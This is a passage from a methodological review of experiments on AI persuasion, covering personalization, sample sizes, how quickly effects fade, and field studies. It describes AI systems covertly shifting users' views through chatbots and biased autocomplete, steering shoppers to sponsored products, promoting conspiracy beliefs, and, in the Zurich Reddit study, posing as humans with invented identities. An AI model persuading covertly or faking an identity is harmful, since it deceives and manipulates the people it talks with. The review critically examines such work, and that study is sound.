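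The original paper reported that difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced this to a calculation error. The correct *P*-value is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

Other researchers still cite the larger figure as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it when explaining why its experiment personalizes every persuasive text. Only the control group reads non-personalized texts, and those are neutral, so the experiment cannot show what personalization adds.

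The result is also hard to compare with those of other chat studies because participants were assigned a side to defend, which is not the case in most chatbot experiments. They spent ten minutes defending that side and tended to move toward it with every kind of opponent except the personalized GPT-4. An opponent could therefore score well partly by keeping participants from persuading themselves.

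How GPT-4 used the facts is unclear. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between its personalized and non-personalized arguments, and they suspect that personalization changed which issues it raised. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room to do more.

### Advertisements written for a personality

Two papers from early 2024 tested profile matching with single messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an "extraverted and enthusiastic" person and one for a "reserved and quiet" person. Participants used a slider to show which advertisement in each pair they found more effective, and then took a personality test.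 They tended to prefer advertisements that matched their levels of extraversion, openness to experience and conscientiousness, but matching on agreeableness had no detectable effect.

The slider measures only how persuasive the advertisements seem. Matz and colleagues later asked people how much they would pay for the phone. Among participants who saw several advertisements, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one phone advertisement and one speech on climate change. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

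In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) showed British participants ten political advertisements and asked them to rate how persuasive each one seemed, from 1 to 5. With real Facebook advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the advertisement's lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. When ChatGPT had rewritten the advertisements for people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.03 points, or less than 1 point on a 100-point scale.

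Simchon and colleagues call these effects "rather small" but argue that they could add up across an electorate. They simulated 100,000 readers and estimated that perfect matching would persuade 2,490 more of them than typical matching. But the simulation counts a reader as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, even if their own view doesn't change. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but that correlation leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained.

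People seem to prefer matching messages even when the tailoring is disclosed. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and the matching effects did not detectably change. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from three studies of pop-up warnings on political advertisements. By contrast, showing people a chatbot's hidden instructions halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Readers already know that an advertisement is trying to sell them something, so a warning about tailoring may give them less new information.

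### Tailored, wrongly tailored and generic messages

Most of Matz and colleagues' studies compared messages tailored to the reader with messages tailored to someone else. Their final study compared tailored advertisements with generic ones, and they count it as further evidence for tailoring. A campaign deciding whether to collect personal data would want to know how a tailored message compares with a good generic one.

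*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) makes both comparisons in one experiment. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to their own attributes, some read one tailored to attributes they did not have, and others read a generic message. The figures below are effects in points, relative to a control group.

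| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the correctly tailored message did 4.7 points better than the wrongly tailored one but 2.8 points worse than the generic one, and both differences were statistically significant. Comparing it only with the wrongly tailored message would have suggested that personalization had a large benefit, when it did worse than no personalization at all. Averaged across the issues, correctly tailored messages did not differ detectably from either alternative.

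A falsely personalized message may repel people. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that falsely personalized donation appeals did worse than both generic and correctly personalized ones. Correct personalization raised more money than a generic appeal in only one of its two studies. A campaign that relies on guesses about people will sometimes guess wrong, so its average result would fall between those for correct and false personalization.

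None of the messages on renewable energy had a detectable effect, probably because nearly everyone already supported it. Messages personalized using nine attributes were not detectably more persuasive than messages personalized using one.

These results do not show that tailoring never works, as Teeny and Matz cautioned in a letter and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. Hackenburg and Margetts had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected that later experiments might find an advantage from tailoring.

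### Three methods in the *Levers* experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues did find one in the *Levers* experiments, but it was small. They tried three ways of giving a chatbot personal information.

- In the first study, the model's instructions included the participant's first rating and written explanation.
- In the second, the team also trained models on conversations that included this information along with nine further details, among them age, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
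- In the second and third studies, the reward model that picked the most persuasive reply could use all of this information when choosing.

Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%. The 11 separate estimates ranged from −0.20 to 0.94, with the highest coming from open models that combined persuasion training with a reward model. Adding information to the instructions made almost no difference on the first ten issues but added 0.62 points on the wider set.

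The gain may be so small partly because the conversations themselves gave the chatbots enough information about people. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for tailored text over generic text, which used no information about its reader.

A more general explanation is that tailoring only helps if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose half the public moves 10 points on hearing that a sugar tax reduces diabetes and 8 points on hearing that it saves hospitals money, while the other half moves 8 points on the first argument and 10 on the second. Either argument alone moves people by 9 points on average. A model that chose the better argument for each person would move them by 10, a gain of 1 point. If it chose correctly for three people in four, the gain would be half a point, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured.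 They interpret their result as support for theories that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways.

### How many people it takes to see the difference

An experiment that compares two equal groups needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. Here δ is the difference that the researchers hope to detect, and σ is the residual standard deviation, the spread that remains in people's final ratings after adjusting for their first ones. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a true difference of size δ four times in five.

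With a residual standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 × 2.8² × 15² ÷ 5², or about 140 people per group. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 25 times as many, or about 3,500 per group.

| Difference to detect (points) | People per group, residual SD of 15 | People per group, residual SD of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 560 |
| 1 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
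| 0.43 | 19,000 | 76,000 |

The standard errors in the *Levers* paper imply a residual standard deviation of 15 to 18 points. Judging by the width of its intervals, the debate study had a residual standard deviation probably nearer 30, partly because one question with five options is a cruder measure than the average of three sliders. The debate study had 150 people in each GPT-4 group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points between those groups, which is more than the entire effect of an average conversation in the *Levers* experiments. The *Levers* estimate has a standard error of 0.11 points, small enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 points.

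Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If personal facts really add half a point, a study the size of Salvi and colleagues' would find a significant benefit only when chance pushed its estimate above about 7 points.

### Putting the results on one scale

Salvi and colleagues reported the main result of the debate study in three ways, which give very different impressions of its size. They expressed the 81.2% rise in odds as 0.36 of a step on their five-option scale, or 9 points out of 100. They also wrote that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This last figure is calculated from the odds ratio (1.812 ÷ 2.812), leaves out ties, and is not the share of opponents GPT-4 persuaded.

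The personalization part of the result can be roughly converted to points in the same way. If 81.2% corresponds to 9 points, then 48.7% corresponds to about 6 on a logarithmic scale, where odds ratios add. Combining this conversion with the *P*-value that Hackenburg and Margetts report gives approximate intervals for the comparison between a personalized AI and a generic one.

| Study | Gain from personalization (points) | 95% interval |
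|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 6 | −0.4 to 12 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, written messages | −1.4 | −3.6 to 0.8 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

All three intervals include a gain of half a point, so the studies do not contradict each other. The amount of data supplied does not explain the differences between their estimates, since the largest estimate comes from a study that gave the model only six facts. The benefit could still be greater in a debate than in an ordinary conversation, but a study with 150 people per group is too small to show that.

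Current evidence suggests that giving a chatbot a few details about a person makes it slightly more persuasive, but that giving it better instructions helps much more. In the *Levers* experiments, instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about five times as much as personalization did.

### Memory and long histories

The models in these experiments had little information about each participant. An assistant that someone has used for a year may have details about their health, their worries and their arguments with relatives, along with evidence of which kinds of advice they follow. The person may also have come to trust it. None of the experiments above tested anything like this, and newer models may make better use of the information they have.

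The closest experiment so far, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long intake survey, and a third had no information about the person. The experiment did not measure persuasion. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot, and their view of its competence and usefulness, depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

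The chatbots were not trying to change anyone's mind, so the trial did not test whether memory helps an AI that is trying to persuade people. It could also have missed small effects. The researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be 9 points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 30.

Other work covers parts of the problem. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations in which the same people discussed one topic, such as climate change, over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, which allows comparisons between models but not between a chatbot with memory and one without. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to persuade the same user over years. The system records past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that have worked on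 them and the concessions made. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies models that adapt to a person's physiological signals without telling them.

A direct test would have people use an assistant for several weeks and then have it argue for a policy, with its memory switched on for a random half of them and off for the rest. Detecting a 1-point benefit from memory would take about 3,500 people in each half, all of whom would have to stay in the study to the end.

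## Follow-up surveys and the decay of effects

Most of the effects described so far come from answers people gave within minutes of a conversation. To find out how much of an effect lasts, researchers contact the same people weeks or months later and ask them the same questions. Roughly 40% of the initial effect remained after one month in the *Levers* experiments, and 14% remained after five to ten months in the contest with human persuaders.

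### How researchers measure retention

Suppose the sugar-tax researchers survey everyone again a month later. The group that heard the case for the tax now averages 52 and the gardening group 47. The effect has fallen from 12 points to 5, so retention is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. The researchers need answers from both groups because something else, such as a documentary about diabetes, could have raised everyone's support in the meantime.

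To calculate retention, the immediate and later effects must be measured in the same people. Suppose a conversation moves participants by 12 points on average, but moves the half who later return for the follow-up by 15, perhaps because people who enjoyed it were more likely to return. If the effect in this half is 5 points at follow-up, their retention is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Dividing by 12 would overstate it as 42%.

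Participants who don't return cause a further problem, because the two groups may lose different kinds of people. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting, but only for traits they measured. For example, if young participants return at half the rate of older ones, each young person who returns counts double.

Bounding instead calculates the lowest and highest possible effects. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people return in the treatment group and 650 of 1,000 in the control group, which talked about gardening. If the persuasive conversation made nobody less likely to return, about 50 of the 700 would not have come back had they been in the control group, but the researchers can't tell which 50. They first drop the 50 people with the highest ratings, which gives the lowest possible effect, and then drop the 50 with the lowest ratings, which gives the highest. If ratings have a standard deviation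 of 30, each step changes the treatment group's average by about 4.4 points. A later effect of 5 points could therefore be anything from 0.6 to 9.4, a wide range for a modest gap in return rates.

### Hiding the link to the first survey

Returning participants may remember what the first study was about and again give answers they think will please the researchers. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to prevent this with an obfuscated follow-up, a second survey that looks unrelated to the first.

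In December 2024, 811 Americans rated US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale and then talked with GPT-4o for six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot argued for the middle option, keeping support at its current level. In the control group, it discussed the same subject without arguing for a change of view. The persuasive chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control chatbot did.

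Walter later invited the same people to another survey from a Prolific account with a different researcher's name. The survey had a new layout and color scheme, and it included filler questions alongside the one about Ukraine. Of the original participants, 70.1% responded, on average 29 days after the first survey. The effect was still statistically significant.

This is good evidence that politeness was not the whole explanation, since few people try to please a researcher they don't think they have met. However, some participants may have recognized the question about Ukraine, because it was the same one as before. The control chatbot was also not entirely neutral, because it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. This may have hardened their views and accounted for part of the gap between the groups.

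### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first *Levers* study after one month. The effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen to 36% of its immediate size in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The conversations had first moved opinion by about 9 points, so 3 or 4 points remained. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Levers* paper and the paper on elections, gave AFP a higher figure for Britain, around half. He added that social scientists rarely find any effect that lasts a month (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

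Persuasion by humans can also have effects that last for weeks. Chen and colleagues surveyed 3,412 people five weeks after an experiment that compared a chatbot with a human advocate on video. Both still had detectable effects on opinions about immigration, and the two effects did not detectably differ.

The estimate for the US election is less secure. Lin and colleagues recontacted participants more than a month after the experiment and reported that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. This figure does not come from comparing the two groups at follow-up. It comes from a regression on individual participants' changes:

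$$t_2 - t_0 = a + b\,(t_1 - t_0) + c\,t_0$$

Here *t*₀ is a person's rating before the conversation, *t*₁ the rating just after it and *t*₂ the rating at follow-up. The slope *b* is 1 if people keep all of their initial change and 0 if they keep none. The estimate was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44). It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed the 16% of participants who did not return had gone back to their first rating.

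Lin and colleagues chose the slope because it detects lasting effects more reliably than comparing the groups at follow-up. They simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and decay. The slope was statistically significant in 85% of the combinations, and the follow-up comparison was significant in 41%.

However, the slope can be positive even when a conversation has persuaded nobody. Someone whose opinion is really 60 might slip and answer 50 at first, then answer 60 after the conversation and 60 again a month later. That looks like a 10-point change that lasted. Including the first rating in the regression reduces this problem but does not remove it. If all three ratings correlate with one another at *r* and the conversation has no effect at all, the slope is

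$$b = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

or 0.44 when *r* is 0.8. The simulations could not reveal the problem, because they included no noise in the first two ratings and so treated every difference between them as persuasion.

The two methods can give very different results, as the voting data show. Judging by the slopes, 50% of the change in intentions to vote for Harris lasted, and 63% of the change in intentions to vote for Trump. But when the researchers compared the groups at follow-up, the effect on Harris's share was 2.97 percentage points, almost the same as the 3.06 measured right after the conversation, while the effect on Trump's share was 0.04. Both follow-up estimates are uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

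Random assignment protects only one of the two methods, the comparison between groups. By that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained at follow-up, and the remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. Vargiu and Nai cite the one-third figure as evidence against the view that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential, an argument that the British follow-up supports better than the American one.

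### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

An earlier experiment suggested that some changes last longer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory, such as the idea that the 9/11 attacks were a government plot, with a language model that argued against it. After three rounds of conversation, belief in the theories fell by up to 20%, and the reduction could last two months, according to the review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024).

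The result encouraged hopes that AI could permanently correct false beliefs, but models can also promote them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and substantially changed average belief in both directions. Arguing against the theory produced more of the largest changes, so accurate information may have had some advantage.

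The researchers also found that a later correction reversed the increase in belief, so how long a false belief lasts depends partly on whether anyone corrects it. Participants received the correction without asking for it, but someone misled by a chatbot at home may never look for one.

### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up so far comes from the 2026 study comparing AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants from the AI, human-persuader and neutral-chat groups to take a new survey. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on opinion, 2,782 again rated the policies they had discussed. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the one with professional canvassers.

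| | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

Both columns of effects come from the same conversations, which is why the immediate effects differ slightly from those in the original analysis.

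AI's effect was still detectable at follow-up and the humans' effect was not, possibly because AI's effect was larger to begin with. A larger effect takes longer to become undetectable even if it fades at the same rate. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, it would have been 1.0 point, well within their interval, so the results do not establish that AI's influence fades more slowly.

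Return rates did not differ between people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human. AI's advantage also remained under both reweighting and bounding. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, which normally leaves more freedom to pick a favorable analysis. But they limited that freedom by reusing the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects.

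They argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by inattentive answers or a wish to please. That is convincing, but only for the 1.9 points that remained. A wish to please could still account for some of the 11 points that disappeared.

In a separate follow-up to the fundraising experiment about four and a half months later, participants received another £1 bonus and again decided how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence per person to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

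These results do not show that effects on behavior fade faster than effects on opinion. If 14% of AI's original lead had survived, the remaining lead would have been about 2 pence, which is well within the interval. The second decision also involved a new request, and some people who had donated in the spring may have felt they had already done their part.

### Testing a simple decay curve

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the effect remained, far more than a constant rate of decay would predict. If 40% survives one month and the same fraction survives each month after that, the share left after *t* months is 0.4 to the power *t*. After ten months that is about 0.01%, which would have reduced AI's original 12.9 points to about a thousandth of a point. The shorter delay in the canvasser experiment does not explain the difference, because the formula predicts only 1% even at five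 months.

Other curves slow down over time. One possibility is that later information dilutes the conversation. Suppose again that an opinion is the average of *n* pieces of information and that a conversation adds *k* more. If everyday life then adds *m* pieces a month, of the same kind that the person had heard before the conversation, the share of the effect left after *t* months is

$$\frac{n + k}{n + k + mt}$$

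Each new piece changes the average less than the one before, so the decay slows. Alternatively, some people may change their minds permanently while the rest drift back. The table sets all three curves to 40% at one month and also sets the last one to 14% at ten months.

| Type of decay | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 40% | 6% | 0.01% | Practically 0% |
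| Dilution by later information | 40% | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| Part permanent, part fading | 40% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

The interval around the 1.9 points corresponds to retention of roughly 3% to 26%, so both of the slower curves fit the data. Researchers could hardly distinguish the two curves with a follow-up at three months, but they might with one at two years.

This test has a serious weakness, because the 40% and the 14% come from different experiments. The 40% is the one-month figure for GPT-4o, while the 14% is a later figure for several newer models, which had longer conversations on ten issues that debaters had picked. Nobody measured the contest's effects at one month, so they could have decayed at a constant rate. If each month left 82% of the previous month's effect, 14% would remain after ten months.

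To measure how effects decay, researchers could randomly divide an experiment's participants into three groups and recontact one group after one month, another after three months and the last after ten. Each person should answer only one follow-up, because answering might itself refresh their memory of the conversation.

An average can also hide how individuals change. If each person's shift fades at a constant rate but the rates differ, the average will fall quickly at first and more slowly later. The people whose shifts fade fastest soon stop contributing to the effect, so what remains comes from people whose shifts last longer.

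### Why some changes may last longer

In the dilution model, how long an effect lasts depends on how much a person hears afterward compared with what they already know. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone has heard 20 things about a ballot measure and a chatbot adds six. If they hear two more in the following month, 93% of the change remains, compared with 46% if a campaign brings 30 more. Dilution is one possible reason why a belief about an event from decades ago might outlast a preference between presidential candidates, since the Americans in the election experiment spent the following month in the middle of a presidential campaign.

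Psychologists have also found that attitude changes tend to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's long, rapid messages may have left little time for this, so one might expect its effects to fade faster than the humans'. They did not find faster fading, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

One experiment appears to show an effect that grew with time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was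 above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, it discussed neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effects strengthened, citing larger standardized effects after two weeks. But neither further change was statistically significant, and with so few participants, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

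The control conversations suggest that the effect shrank. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same direction as regression to the mean. In a supplementary analysis of acts that people had rated above 5 before a neutral chat, ratings fell significantly during the two weeks, although no chatbot had argued for leniency. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about level. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion, but the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed. The results for low ratings were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

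They also suggest that AI's influence may outlast ordinary social influence, citing earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. But going along with a group is a different process from accepting an argument, and the human advocate in Chen and colleagues' experiment still had an effect after five weeks.

### When a short-lived effect still matters

How long a persuasive effect lasts matters less when people act on it immediately. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could sign moments after the conversation, and a signature still counts if the signer loses interest a month later. The same is true of a vote, and often of a signed contract or a bank transfer. An action can also prolong the influence. The petition signers agreed to receive updates from the organization, which could then keep trying to persuade them.

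For elections, the timing of the conversation could matter as much as its immediate effect. On the dilution curve above, 95% of an effect remains after a day, 74% after a week and 40% after a month. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last few days before the vote, or while people have a postal ballot in front of them. The shortest follow-up delay in these studies was two weeks, so they provide little direct evidence about the first few days after a conversation, which would matter most to such a campaign.

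Repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each conversation adds 9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. Over many months, the effect right after a conversation approaches 9 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 15 points, before falling to about 6 points by the next one.

That calculation assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. But the model may run out of new arguments, or the listener may become wary, as quiz takers did after Claude had misled them in the experiment with paid human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains or compounds the effects. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found only a very small shift from a chatbot that argued covertly over eight weeks. A more direct test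 would randomly assign people to one, three or six openly persuasive conversations about the same policy and recontact everyone at the same interval after the last one.

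## Field experiments and the problem of exposure

In a paid study, nearly everyone assigned to a persuasive conversation has one. Orchinik and Rand required at least three exchanges, and participants in the *Levers* experiments had to complete two turns to keep their fee. Outside a study, people can delete a campaign's message unread or close the chat after one line.

Chen and colleagues use a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller to describe what paid studies leave out. A voter must first *receive* a message, by encountering it and paying attention, before they can *accept* it by changing their mind. The average effect on everyone a persuader tries to reach is therefore

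$$\text{average effect} = \text{share who receive the message} \times \text{average effect on those people}$$

Paid experiments expose nearly every participant to the message and estimate its effect on them. If only one person in a hundred receives the message outside the experiment, a 10-point effect on those who receive it averages 0.1 points across the whole audience. People who choose to talk with a political chatbot may also react differently from paid participants, so the 10-point effect might not hold for them.

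### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Kalla tested both steps together in a preregistered field experiment, published in November 2026. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used the same kind of chatbot without the modification.
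- A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The group with the unmodified chatbot provides a check on regression to the mean.

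Even with 3,160 people, an effect of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were the same size and people's first and final ratings correlated at 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.03 and the 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10. Even the top of that range is only about a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

Fading may explain part of the gap. Some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old by the final survey, while the open conversation came at the end. But if the open conversation's effect fell to 40% of its initial size after a month, as in the *Levers* follow-up, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

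### Low dose, subtlety or resistance

The covert effect is an average over the whole group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. The implied effect on people who received the covert arguments therefore depends on how many people raised the subject. The table shows how large that effect would have to be to produce an average of 0.034 if the chatbot had no effect on anyone else.

| Share of users who discussed the policy | Effect on those users (standard deviations) | Compared with the open conversation |
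|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.03 | 9% |

In the first row, covert arguments are almost as persuasive as open ones but rarely reach anyone, while in the last row they reach everyone but barely persuade them. The share of people reached was probably well below 100%, because many people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question, and a single economic policy is a much narrower subject than an election.

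One way to separate the explanations is to compare only the people in each group who bring up the policy. The two chatbots should behave alike until the policy first comes up, so these people should be similar in both groups. Comparing them would show how well covert arguments work when someone receives them. Comparing people within the covert group by how often they discuss the policy would be less reliable, since people who often bring up economic policy probably differ from those who don't.

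Subtlety could also weaken the effect, because a chatbot helping someone understand their mortgage can add only a sentence or two about policy before the persuasion becomes obvious, while one that persuades openly can fill the whole conversation with evidence.

Resistance is a less likely explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people discount a chatbot whose aim they know. But the open conversation, where the persuader was easiest to recognize, had ten times the effect of the covert chatbot. Resistance could explain the gap only if people noticed the covert chatbot's slant and resisted it much more than they resisted open advocacy.

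### Biased writing assistants

Biased autocomplete, another covert form of persuasion, had a much larger effect. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues in two preregistered experiments. As some participants typed, an AI suggested completions that favored one side, and those participants' attitudes moved toward the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, or roughly 12 points out of 100.

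The AI favored left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing positions on fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. The autocomplete suggestions also had more influence than similar suggestions shown as static text, according to *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Participants mostly did not notice the bias or the change in their own views, Scientific American reported.

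Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterward reduced the shift. In *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that this was surprising because both methods can protect people from misinformation. Orchinik and Rand, by contrast, found that a general warning cut a chatbot's influence by about half.

The difference may lie in who seems to be speaking. In a chat, a person who has been warned can discount what the AI says. Autocompleted words become part of the person's own essay, and people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written. But Particle.news reports a shift even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, so adopting the words cannot fully explain the shift.

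The writing experiments removed the problem of exposure. The researchers chose the subject, the suggestions appeared while people were thinking about it, and the attitude survey followed the task. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot could address the subject only when it came up. Both forms of influence were covert, so the contrast suggests that low exposure contributed more than subtlety to Kalla's weak result. The comparison isn't decisive, because receiving a stream of suggestions while writing one's own argument differs greatly from hearing an occasional remark from a chatbot.

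Shopping is another setting where the subject always comes up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. Unknown to the participants, a fifth of the products were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products. Someone choosing a book has asked for suggestions and may have no strong preference, so lack of exposure probably limits covert advertising much less than covert political persuasion.

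### The unauthorized experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

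The researchers operated AI accounts that posed as ordinary users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract written before the experiment ended, describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. "Community-aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

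| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% (13%–25%) |
| AI, generic | 17% (12%–23%) |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% (5%–14%) |
| Human baseline | 3% (2%–3%) |

Nobody on the forum had consented to take part. The researchers contacted the moderators only on March 17, 2025, after the experiment was over, and the moderators told users on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team's preprint was taken down.

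The comments themselves were also deceptive. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of them, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or personal history. The extended abstract cites approval by the university's ethics committee and states that a researcher reviewed every comment to prevent harm, but that review evidently allowed invented identities.

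The results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The researchers randomized which of three kinds of AI reply each post received, but not whether the replies came from an AI or a human, so the comparison with humans is observational. They excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. They also had the AI draft 16 replies to each post, used another model to choose the best, and usually published it within the hour. The human baseline included every direct reply, however careless. The researchers report that the AI's advantage held when they accounted for timing, but that adjustment doesn't address the other differences.

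In the period covered by the abstract, the AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded 583 of them because they were later deleted. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rate for personalized and generic replies would fall to about 8%. That is still above the human baseline, though the baseline might also fall if deleted posts were counted the same way.

Invented identities make the cause of any advantage unclear, because users might have awarded a delta for a good argument or for a false claim of experience. The released archive does not label comments by model or condition, so outsiders cannot separate these two causes by comparing conditions. Personalized and generic replies earned deltas at almost the same rate, which fits the small benefit of personalization in larger experiments.

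Although this was a field experiment, it provides little evidence about exposure. The posters had asked strangers to change their minds and expected replies, whereas a campaign has to reach people who made no such request.

### What it costs to start a conversation

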